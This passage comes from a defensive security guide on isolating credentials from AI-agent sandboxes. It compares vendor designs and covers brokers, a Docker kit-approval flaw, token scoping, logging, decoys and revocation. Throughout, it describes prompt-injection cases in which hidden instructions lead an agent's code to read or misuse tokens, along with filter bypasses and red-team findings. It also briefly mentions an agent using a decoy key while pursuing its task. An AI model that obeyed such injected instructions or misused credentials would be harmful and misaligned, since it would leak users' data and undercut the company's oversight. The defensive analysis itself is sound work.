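A service can also send the credential back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for some kinds of secret and masks any copies it finds, including copies in a few common encodings. Docker warns that this cannot catch every way a service might transform a secret. A company can reduce the risk by letting the broker forward only the operations the agent needs.

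### Where three companies put the harness

Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs customers' agents on Anthropic's servers. At first, the harness and the code Claude generated shared one container, which also held credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection therefore only had to make Claude read its own environment, and an attacker who got the credentials could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

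Anthropic moved the harness out of the sandbox. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it an instruction and getting text back. Credentials for outside services are kept in a *vault*, a separate store for secrets. When Claude uses a connected tool, the call goes through a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy takes the matching credential from the vault and contacts the service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential, so even an attacker who took over the harness would not find it there.

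OpenAI made the same separation in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers who run their own agents. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (OpenAI, 2026) tells developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft. Developers can supply their own sandbox or use one from seven supported providers, including Daytona, E2B and Vercel.

Even after the harness is moved, the model's code still needs a safe way to log in to other services. OpenAI recommends a broker for this in the security guidance for its hosted agents. In OpenAI's example, tools in the sandbox send their requests to an outside proxy, which adds credentials for approved destinations. The developer has to set this up, and the design offers no protection if they put a key in the sandbox's environment instead.

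GitHub takes a different approach in Agentic Workflows, its product for running coding agents on software projects. The harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, stays in the same container as the code it runs, but GitHub keeps the credentials out of that container. A proxy in another container holds the key for calling the model. A gateway in a third container holds the credentials for connected tools and starts those tools in separate containers.

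All of GitHub's containers run on one virtual machine and share its kernel. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists reading another component's memory among the attacks the design should withstand, and the design relies on the kernel and container software to prevent it. GitHub warns that its other guarantees may not hold if that layer fails. This makes the separation between containers weaker than separation between machines, particularly against models that can find kernel flaws.

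| Product | Where the harness runs | What holds the credentials | What hostile code can still read or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Outside the sandbox | A vault, with a proxy that adds them to requests | Connected tools, and any secret in a file or environment variable |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | Outside the sandbox | A broker, if the developer sets one up | The environment key, and any secret the developer adds |
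| GitHub Agentic Workflows | In the agent's container | A model proxy and a tool gateway, each in its own container | The model and the permitted tools |

### Why Anthropic's agents started faster

Anthropic measured how long sessions waited for the model's first output. After the split, the median wait fell by about 60% and the 95th percentile by more than 90%.

In the old design, the model could not begin until its container was ready. Each session had to copy the code repository, start its processes and fetch any waiting events, even if it never ran code. In the new design, the harness reads the session's history from a log stored outside the container and calls the model immediately. It creates a container only when the model issues a command to run.

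A session that needs no code therefore skips the set-up, while one that does still waits for a container, but only after the model has begun to respond. The percentages do not mean that containers start faster or that whole tasks finish sooner. Anthropic gives no figure for the time the credential proxy adds to each tool call.

Anthropic also had reasons for the split that were unrelated to theft. Previously, a session was lost if its container failed. Engineers could barely investigate a stuck session because the container often held the customer's data. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. A team that has trouble justifying the split on security grounds could therefore base much of its case on speed and reliability.

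### Secrets that still enter the sandbox

Anthropic handles code repositories differently from other tools. When it sets up a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to clone the code, then builds the token into the Git remote. Git can then push and pull changes without the agent handling the token.

Anthropic does not explain whether the remote contains the token or the address of a proxy that adds it. If the remote contains the token, hostile code can read it. Anthropic says it made its tokens unreachable from the sandbox, which suggests a proxy. A customer could check by connecting a test repository, using a token that grants access to nothing else, and listing the remotes from inside a session. Until then, it is safer to assume that hostile code can read the token.

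Pluto Security tested Managed Agents from the inside and found that the agent could see environment variables, attached files and its standing instructions. Credentials in the vault never entered the sandbox, and the agent could not list them. Pluto's attempts to bypass the sandbox's network proxy and to reach a cloud metadata service all failed.

Pluto found that the default settings, as of April 2026, allowed connections to any website and let the agent run commands without asking for approval. A customer who followed the introductory guide would have had strong protection for credentials in the vault but very little for confidential files. Even without stealing the file store's token, an attacker could have sent out every document the agent had downloaded with it.

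GitHub's design also has gaps. Coding agents need compilers and other tools already on the runner, so GitHub lets the agent read most of the runner's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This protects credentials only if someone thought to cover every folder that might hold them. According to *Security Architecture*, the agent also gets access to the runner's home folder, where command-line tools often save logins.

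GitHub creates the model proxy only for agents that support it. GitHub uses one-shot tokens because some tokens reach the agent's container. "Zero secrets" therefore better describes GitHub's aim than every workflow.

Docker lets whoever writes a *kit* (a package that defines an agent and the settings it runs with) opt out by having the real login token sent into the sandbox. Docker acknowledges that this reduces credential isolation, so users should look for the setting before installing someone else's kit.

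### Using a credential without stealing it

A broker stops hostile code from copying a credential, but the code can still use it. In the running example, the attacker's Python can put the placeholder in a request for the employee's tax records. If the broker checks only that the request is going to the file store, it adds her token, and the store returns the records.

GitHub says its model proxy should not be relied on to authenticate callers inside the agent's container. Any program there can send requests to the model at the customer's expense, but it cannot obtain the key.

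The company is still much better off if the attacker has to work through the broker. A stolen token works from any computer, for anything the token allows, and possibly long after the sandbox is gone. In an experiment with decoy keys, reported in Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), bots first used leaked Amazon keys after a median of 51 seconds. Someone also emptied an OpenAI account about a month after the last leak. An attacker who depends on the broker must act while the session is running and can make only the requests the broker forwards. The company can also cut off access at once by closing the session.

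Anthropic argues that narrow permissions are not enough by themselves, because they rely on assumptions about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox. But the same argument applies to the requests a broker permits. A more capable agent under an attacker's control will find more harmful ways to use them, so installing a broker but leaving its permissions broad solves only part of the problem.

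### Checks that narrow misuse

The broker can apply several checks before it adds a credential. The table shows how they could work for the employee's sales comparison. Each row adds a check to those above it.

| Check | Rule | What hostile code can still do with her token |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Only the file store | Read, change, share or delete any file that the token covers |
| Method | Only requests that read | Read any file that the token covers |
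| Resource | Only the two sales spreadsheets | Read those two spreadsheets |
| Session | Only this sandbox, until the task ends | Read those two spreadsheets until the task ends |

Even with every check in place, hostile code can falsify the comparison the employee asked for, because the broker controls access to her files but not what the program does with the numbers.

#### Destination

How the broker inserts the credential affects how well the destination check works. A broker that overwrites the login header in every request prevents hostile code from using an attacker's account at an approved service. Anthropic's session-token proxy for Cowork prevents this by rejecting any credential other than the session token. A broker that only replaces placeholders may forward a request carrying the attacker's own key unchanged, because the request contains no placeholder.

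The broker also needs to control where in a request it puts the credential. Docker has an experimental feature, *custom secrets*, for services it doesn't already support. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* says that the proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request. Hostile code might have been able to put the placeholder in a document or message sent to the approved service, where the attacker could then read the real key. The proxy now replaces the placeholder only in specified headers. Until version 0.51.0, released on 3 November 2026, Docker also accepted custom secrets for which the user had named no destination.

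#### Method and resource

The broker needs rules specific to each service to check a request's method and resource. Web requests have methods, such as GET for reading and DELETE for deleting, but some services use one method for both reading and writing. A connected tool that offers named operations is easier to restrict. For instance, GitHub's gateway can allow an agent to read bug reports and block the operation that deletes a repository.

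For a resource check, the broker also needs a list of the files the task requires. If the employee picks the two spreadsheets in the assistant's interface, the harness can pass that selection to the broker. The check is much weaker if the model chooses the files, because the supplier's hidden instructions could lead the model to request other ones.

#### Session

The broker must identify each sandbox by something hostile code cannot carry elsewhere, such as the network connection a request arrives on. An attacker can copy a session token from the sandbox, so the broker should reject the token if it comes from any other machine and stop accepting it when the session ends.

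#### Holding back changes

An agent that has to write as well as read needs further limits. In GitHub's design, the agent has read-only access and proposes changes, which the system stores until the agent finishes. The system then checks them against limits the project sets, such as a maximum of three pull requests, and can remove web addresses and secrets from the text. Another AI model scans for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds none, a separate job with write permission makes the changes.

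The checking model reads text that an attacker may have written, so an attacker could manipulate it too. GitHub limits the damage by giving the model no write access and letting it only pass or reject proposals. The numerical limits apply even to proposals it passes. Changes appear only after the agent has finished, so this design would not suit an agent that has to see the effect of one change before making the next.

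The company could use the same idea for the assistant's finished reports. If the assistant normally saves them in a folder shared with the supplier, the harness could hold each one until the employee has looked at it.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-136998) that could make its broker send real keys to an attacker. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered it.

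The flaw concerned third-party kits. A kit specifies which services the agent needs to log in to and which web domains should receive each credential. When a user first runs a third-party kit, Docker asks them to approve the credentials and domains, and saves the answer.

According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on coverage by BleepingComputer, Docker did not compare the domains with that answer on later runs. It checked only that the user had approved the service. An attack could therefore have gone as follows:

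1. A developer installs a harmless kit and approves sending an Anthropic key to Anthropic's domain.
2. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, publishes an update that names the attacker's server as the destination.
3. The developer runs the updated kit. Docker finds the earlier approval for Anthropic and does not ask again.
4. The agent sends a request to the attacker's server, and Docker's proxy adds the real key.

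Docker's log recorded only that it had allowed a connection, not that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator checking the log later would have seen nothing unusual.

The flaw affected 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until the fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the findings do not confirm widespread attacks. Users who ran third-party kits on the affected versions should replace their keys, because they cannot rule out a theft by checking Docker's log.

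The microVM worked correctly throughout, and no real key had to enter it. The attacker only had to change the broker's instructions, some of which came from the kit. Docker's earlier documentation said the kit's own rules and network permissions would still limit where a credential could go, but an attacker who controlled the kit could change those too.

The same documentation said that Docker would ask again if a kit requested new domains, so the design was sound on this point, but the software failed to enforce it. Since the fix, Docker compares each destination with the domains the user approved, keeps separate lists for API keys and login tokens, and treats an approval that names no domain as missing. It also now requires approval for kits in an older format, which could previously use credentials without it.

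### The broker as a target

Without a broker, an attacker who takes over one of the company's sandboxes gets one employee's token. A broker that serves all employees holds everyone's tokens, so a single flaw in it could expose them all. It also has to decrypt and interpret requests that may come from hostile code, so attackers can probe it directly for flaws.

GitHub's tool gateway holds credentials and can also start new containers through Docker. Control over Docker can give access to the host's disk, so an attacker who took over the gateway could gain that access as well as the credentials.

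A company can reduce how much a broker exposes by having it serve fewer people. Docker's proxy for local sandboxes runs on the developer's own computer and holds only that developer's credentials. It can also fetch a credential from a password manager when needed instead of storing it, although by default it keeps the fetched value for 55 minutes. Stored credentials are available to all of a user's sandboxes unless the user restricts them to one.

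A local broker depends on the security of the computer it runs on. On Linux machines without a protected password store, Docker saves credentials in a file that any of the user's programs can read. Docker warns users to keep the programs that fetch credentials outside any folder that the sandbox can change. Otherwise, an agent controlled by an attacker could alter one of those programs, and the broker would run the altered version on the host.

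A hosted vault doesn't depend on the developer's computer, but it makes the account that controls the vault more valuable to an attacker. Anthropic's vault never returns a secret once a customer has saved it. But Pluto found that a single API key gave access to every agent and session in a customer's workspace, and that customers couldn't create narrower roles. Someone who stole that key could presumably start a session that used the vault's credentials without being able to read them. OpenAI has a separate permission for managing vaults, so a developer can withhold it from an application that only needs to start sessions.

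For most companies, a broker is still worth using. Hostile code can read a token stored in the sandbox with one line of Python. To get the same token from a broker, an attacker has to find a flaw in a program that never runs the model's code and that the company can keep small and review closely. The company should run the broker on a separate machine and prevent agents and third-party packages from changing its rules. The broker should also delete each employee's token when her task ends, so that an attacker who breaks in finds only the tokens for tasks in progress.

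## Limiting and detecting the use of a credential

Hostile code can misuse the employee's file-store token by stealing it or by sending requests through a broker. Either way, the harm depends on the token's *reach*: which actions it allows, which resources it covers and how long it works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, also suggests identifying the most serious thing an agent could complete before it needs another, independent decision.

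### What a stolen token yields

Suppose the employee can open 20,000 files in the store, including 40 in the sales folder, and an attacker can download two files a second. These numbers are invented, but the token lifetimes below are realistic, because AWS lets a role's credentials last from 15 minutes to 12 hours.

An attacker who has a working token for *T* seconds can copy at most 2*T* files, or every file the token covers if that is fewer. The table assumes that the sandbox runs for four hours and receives its first token at the start, and that the harness replaces each token as it expires.

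| Token | Files copied with one stolen token | Files copied if the attacker stays and collects each renewal | Longest a stolen token works after the sandbox is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, whole store | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8 hours |
| 15 minutes, whole store | 1,800 | 20,000 | 15 minutes |
| 12 hours, sales folder | 40 | 40 | 8 hours |
| 15 minutes, sales folder | 40 | 40 | 15 minutes |

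With the 12-hour token for the whole store, the attacker can copy every file in under three hours and spend the remaining nine reading new ones. With one 15-minute token, the attacker can copy only 9% of the store, but would presumably take the most valuable files first. If the attacker's code stays in the sandbox, it receives a new token every 15 minutes and finishes copying the store with the twelfth token.

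Restricting the token to one folder protects the other 19,960 files even from an attacker who stays in the sandbox. Shortening the token's lifetime doesn't protect the sales folder, which an attacker can copy in 20 seconds, but it ends the attacker's access soon after the company deletes the sandbox.

The table covers only copying. If the token also allows sharing, one request could give the supplier access to the sales folder that continues after the token expires. A read-only token would prevent this.

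### Giving the sandbox less to steal

The company may not need to put a token in the sandbox. If the employee has already chosen the two spreadsheets, the harness can fetch them and copy them in. Hostile code can then read only those two files from the store. Leaving an AgentCore code interpreter without a role similarly keeps cloud credentials out of the sandbox. Copying files in beforehand doesn't work for an agent that has to search the store to find the files it needs.

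If an agent needs a cloud role, AWS customers can narrow it for one session with a *session policy*. AWS gives the session only the permissions that appear in both the role and the policy, so the policy can't add access. A component outside the sandbox has to request these narrower credentials, because code that can reach the metadata service can get credentials with all of the role's permissions.

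Read-only access is a good default. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change a live system. But read-only access can still expose a lot of data. The default Vertex AI account that Unit 42 took over had only list and read permissions for storage, but it could read every bucket in the customer's project.

Permissions also can't express what a task is for. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but renewing the subscription would commit the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to make. A payment limit wouldn't catch this, so the company needs a separate approval step for new commitments.

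### One identity per agent

If five agents share an account, the account needs the permissions of all five, and an attacker who takes over one agent gets all of those permissions. Google now offers *agent identity*, which gives each deployed agent its own account. According to Google Cloud, no other account can impersonate an agent identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. When the agent acts for a user, the logs record both the agent and the user.

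Google had earlier advised Vertex AI customers to create service accounts. These also allow narrow permissions, but several programs can share one account, and developers can create long-lived keys for it.

An agent with its own identity can still have too much access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains how to grant a permission to every agent in a project or organisation with one command. Google suggests this for basic needs such as logging, and individual grants for sensitive data, but an administrator could use the same command to give every agent access to sensitive data. A *principal access boundary* would limit the damage because it restricts which resources an identity can reach, whatever other permissions it has.

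When a company deletes an agent, the permissions granted to it stay in the company's policies. They no longer work, even for a replacement with the same name and code, because the replacement gets a new identity. Somebody then has to grant the permissions again, which makes a project-wide grant more tempting.

### Tokens that fail elsewhere

Google also ties an agent's tokens for Google Cloud to a certificate issued to that agent. When the agent connects, it must prove that it has the certificate's private key, a procedure called *mutual TLS*. Google then checks that the token belongs to the same certificate. If an attacker copies only the token to another computer, Google rejects it.

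A company can send its agents' traffic through Google's Agent Gateway, which checks whether each agent may use a service. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the service behind it can't check the agent's certificate. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a second check for this case. Google creates one cryptographic proof when it gives the agent its identity, and the gateway supplies another with the request. Google accepts the request only if both proofs were made with the same private key.

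Binding should defeat attacks like Unit 42's, in which the researchers extracted the credentials and used them elsewhere. It does much less against hostile code that stays in the agent's container, since that code can presumably connect just as the agent does. The container also receives the certificate, so an attacker may be able to copy the private key along with the token unless Google blocks access to the key. Each certificate lasts 24 hours. Customers can switch binding off to let agents share tokens, but Google Cloud strongly discourages this.

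A cruder method is to accept a credential only from certain network addresses. For example, the file store could accept the employee's token only from the address that the company's sandboxes use. An attacker inside any of those sandboxes could still use the token. If the provider sends many customers' traffic through one address, an attacker who rented a sandbox from the same provider could use it too.

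### Deleting sandboxes and restricting administrators

In the example above, the attacker could collect 16 tokens because the sandbox ran for four hours. If the company creates a sandbox for each user and task and deletes it after ten minutes, hostile code gets one token and finds no files from earlier work. Anthropic gives each session in its chat product a temporary file system. It gave Cowork's virtual machine a reduced token for each session, which it can revoke while leaving the user's own token valid. Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove anything the attacker has planted elsewhere, such as an instruction in the agent's saved memory.

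Companies also have to control who can bypass the agent. BeyondTrust recommends blocking all but an approved list of identities from running commands on AgentCore machines across the organisation. It also advises checking who may assign roles to AgentCore, because granting that right too widely creates most accidental routes to higher privileges. These controls don't stop prompt injection, which uses the access the agent already has.

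### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which powers an agent may combine. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

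An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable way to check them.

Meta took the idea partly from the Chromium browser project, which has a similarly named rule against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. It also drew on Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's rule is broader than the trifecta because property C includes changes such as deleting files. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, writes that companies' agents often have the whole trifecta.

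The data-analysis assistant has all three properties because it reads the supplier's spreadsheet (A), can open the employee's files (B) and can write to the store (C). The company could remove A by letting the assistant open only files that staff wrote, but then the assistant couldn't use the supplier's figures. To remove B, the company would have to withhold the sales data the assistant needs. Removing C is more practical. The harness can copy in the files, the sandbox can run without network access, and the finished report can go only to the employee.

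An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent first searches the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It may still follow an instruction it read on the web, but it can't send the files out.

#### Work that the rule excludes

The rule excludes many of the unattended jobs that companies want agents to do. An agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies has all three properties. So does a coding agent that sorts strangers' bug reports on a machine that holds secrets and then posts comments. After carrying out its own attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action, Microsoft recommended applying the rule to such workflows.

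Meta concedes that some valuable uses will be hard to fit, especially background jobs where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes other AI systems might eventually supervise these agents, but those systems could also be manipulated.

#### Objections

The rule allows all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions, but people approve most of what an agent requests. Meta itself mentions a user who blindly confirms a warning. Requiring approval for a few important actions, and clearly showing the recipient and the data each time, is more useful than requiring it for every command.

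It is also hard to be sure that a property is absent. A company that used AgentCore's sandbox mode in 2025 could reasonably have thought it had blocked external communication, but code could still send data out through name lookups. Untrustworthy input is even harder to exclude. The internal coding agent in Meta's example filters data by author, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise the harmful prompt came from the agent's trusted user.

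An agent with only two of the properties can still cause serious harm. One that can access and change sensitive systems can delete a live database by mistake, even without an attacker. One with no access to private data can still send spam or attack other websites. Meta says the rule doesn't cover such problems and should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

The rule applies only to a single session, but instructions planted in saved memory carry over to later ones, so the company would also have to treat that memory as untrusted input.

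Despite these problems, the rule is a good first test of a design because a team can apply it in minutes without estimating how often injection succeeds. But it does not distinguish access to one folder from access to the whole store, so the team still has to work out what each token can access.

### What AgentCore's logs record

Someone investigating a theft from AgentCore would probably start with CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services. According to BeyondTrust, CloudTrail by default records when someone creates an AgentCore resource and assigns its role, but not the calls an attacker would then use to run a command, submit code or control the browser.

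Customers can see those calls only if they turn on *data events*, for which AWS charges extra. Each event records the caller, time, source address and resource, but not the command or code. The request to the metadata service doesn't appear either, because it never leaves the microVM.

Data events can expose an outsider who calls the interpreter directly. They are much less useful against prompt injection, because the caller is then the company's own harness making its usual calls. In that case, investigators need the code itself, which only the application logs contain.

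| Product | Log of submitted commands or code |
|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | AWS creates a log automatically, and it contains each command sent directly to the machine |
| Code Interpreter | None until the customer sets up application logs, which contain the code and its output |
| Custom Browser | None; the available logs contain only session details |

BeyondTrust suggests an alert for commands that contain the metadata service's address. This would catch a careless attacker, but it checks text in the same way as the AgentCore filter that Sonrai Security's researchers bypassed, so a lack of alerts is not good evidence that no attack happened.

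#### Logs that contain secrets

In BeyondTrust's test, the Code Interpreter's application log contained the stolen credentials because the code had printed them. A sample log published by Sumo Logic, which sells log-analysis software, also contains the code and its output in plain text. A company that turns on these logs to detect credential theft may therefore expose working credentials and customer data to everyone who can read the logs.

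OpenAI advises companies to keep the details needed to reconstruct an action and to minimise or redact sensitive content. For AWS credentials, a company could remove the secret key and the temporary token from its logs but keep the access key ID, which does not grant access on its own and helps investigators find later uses of the same credentials. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, so the company should also restrict who can read the logs and delete them when it no longer needs them.

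### Activity hidden by a virtual machine

Many companies run *endpoint detection and response* software, which watches programs and files on employees' computers for signs of attack. A virtual machine looks like one large process to this software, as Anthropic had to explain to companies evaluating Cowork.

Recording requests at a proxy or broker outside the virtual machine is safer than relying on monitoring software inside it, which hostile code could turn off if it became root. A broker that adds the employee's token can log every file the sandbox requests, and code inside the sandbox can't alter that log.

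Such a log doesn't show why the agent made a request. Anthropic points out that after a successful injection, the log shows only an authorised call that worked. To detect the injection, an investigator would have to notice, for example, that the agent opened tax records during a sales comparison.

### Spotting a stolen credential in use

AWS logs the use of stolen role credentials under the role's own name, so the name doesn't identify the thief. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026), a detection rule from the security software vendor Elastic, instead raises an alert when an AgentCore role successfully calls an AWS service it hasn't called in the previous seven days. The rule ignores services that agents normally use, such as those for running models and writing logs.

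Despite its title, the rule doesn't check where the call came from. Elastic leaves that to the investigator, who should compare the network address with AgentCore's. The rule would miss a thief who used only services the agent already uses, for example to copy extra files from S3. It also misses roles whose names don't follow AgentCore's usual pattern, and it will raise a false alarm when developers give an agent a new job.

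Misuse is easier to detect when each credential has one narrow use, because almost any call looks normal on a key that ten workflows share. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for new addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls to functions the workflow has never used.

#### Decoys

A *decoy credential* is a fake key placed where an attacker would look. No legitimate program needs it, so an attempt to use it suggests someone has been searching for secrets. In Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter*, Ram Varadarajan recommends putting decoy credentials and decoy storage locations inside AgentCore sandboxes. Varadarajan runs Acalvio, which sells such decoys, but they are easy to try, and defenders don't need to know the attacker's method to use them.

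The alarm should go off when the decoy credential is used, not when it is read, because an agent may open such files during harmless work, as Claude Code did in grith's test. An agent might also use the decoy while trying to finish its task, with no attacker involved, and the company would probably still want to know. The decoy must have no permissions. It won't catch hostile code that takes only the employee's real token, and by the time the alarm goes off, the attacker may already have other secrets.

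### What to do after a suspected exposure

If the company suspects that hostile code has read a credential, it should act in this order:

1. Revoke the credential, so that copies stop working.
2. End the sandbox session, so that hostile code can't collect another one.
3. Rotate every secret the sandbox could reach, by replacing each with a new one.
4. Review what the credential did from the earliest possible moment of exposure.

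The company needs to both stop the task and revoke the credential. OpenAI warns that a stopped task's tokens may still work elsewhere, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

#### Revoking an AWS role

AWS can't recall temporary credentials, but it checks their permissions each time someone uses them. A company can therefore disable them by changing the role's policy, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. The change may not take effect for a few minutes.

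AWS has a button for revoking a role's active sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it blocks everyone who assumed the role before the button was clicked or within about 30 seconds afterwards. Credentials from later sessions work normally, so hostile code still in the sandbox can wait for the metadata service to supply new ones and carry on.

To close this gap, the company can first attach a policy that denies the role all access, including in new sessions. It can then delete the sandbox, revoke the active sessions and remove the policy. If it removed the policy without revoking the sessions, any unexpired stolen credentials would work again. The deny policy interrupts every agent that uses the role, which is another reason to give each agent its own role. AWS can also block a single session, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who had moved to a session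 with a different name.

When the company revokes the employee's forwarded token, it also has to revoke any refresh token. Some services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.

#### Revoking before rotating

The Trivy attack of March 2026 shows the danger of replacing secrets while an attacker still has access. Attackers stole a privileged token from the project in late February. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. They published the malicious versions on 19 March. On 22 March, after Aqua thought it had contained the attack, the attackers returned, published more malicious software and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

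OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, adds that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. Replacing them took several days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets. Neither account establishes that they did. A company can avoid this risk by revoking every old credential before creating new ones, and by creating the new ones on a machine the attacker never reached, though its services may stop working in the meantime.

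#### Reviewing what happened

Reviewers should first look for changes that revoking the credential would not undo. In the running example, hostile code might have shared a folder with the supplier, altered a spreadsheet or planted an instruction in the assistant's memory. The company should also separate attempts its controls blocked from those that succeeded.

If the logs are missing, the company can't tell which files the attacker opened, so it has to assume that the attacker copied every file the token gave access to. That would be 40 files if the token covered only the sales folder, or all 20,000 if it covered the whole store and the attacker had a few hours.
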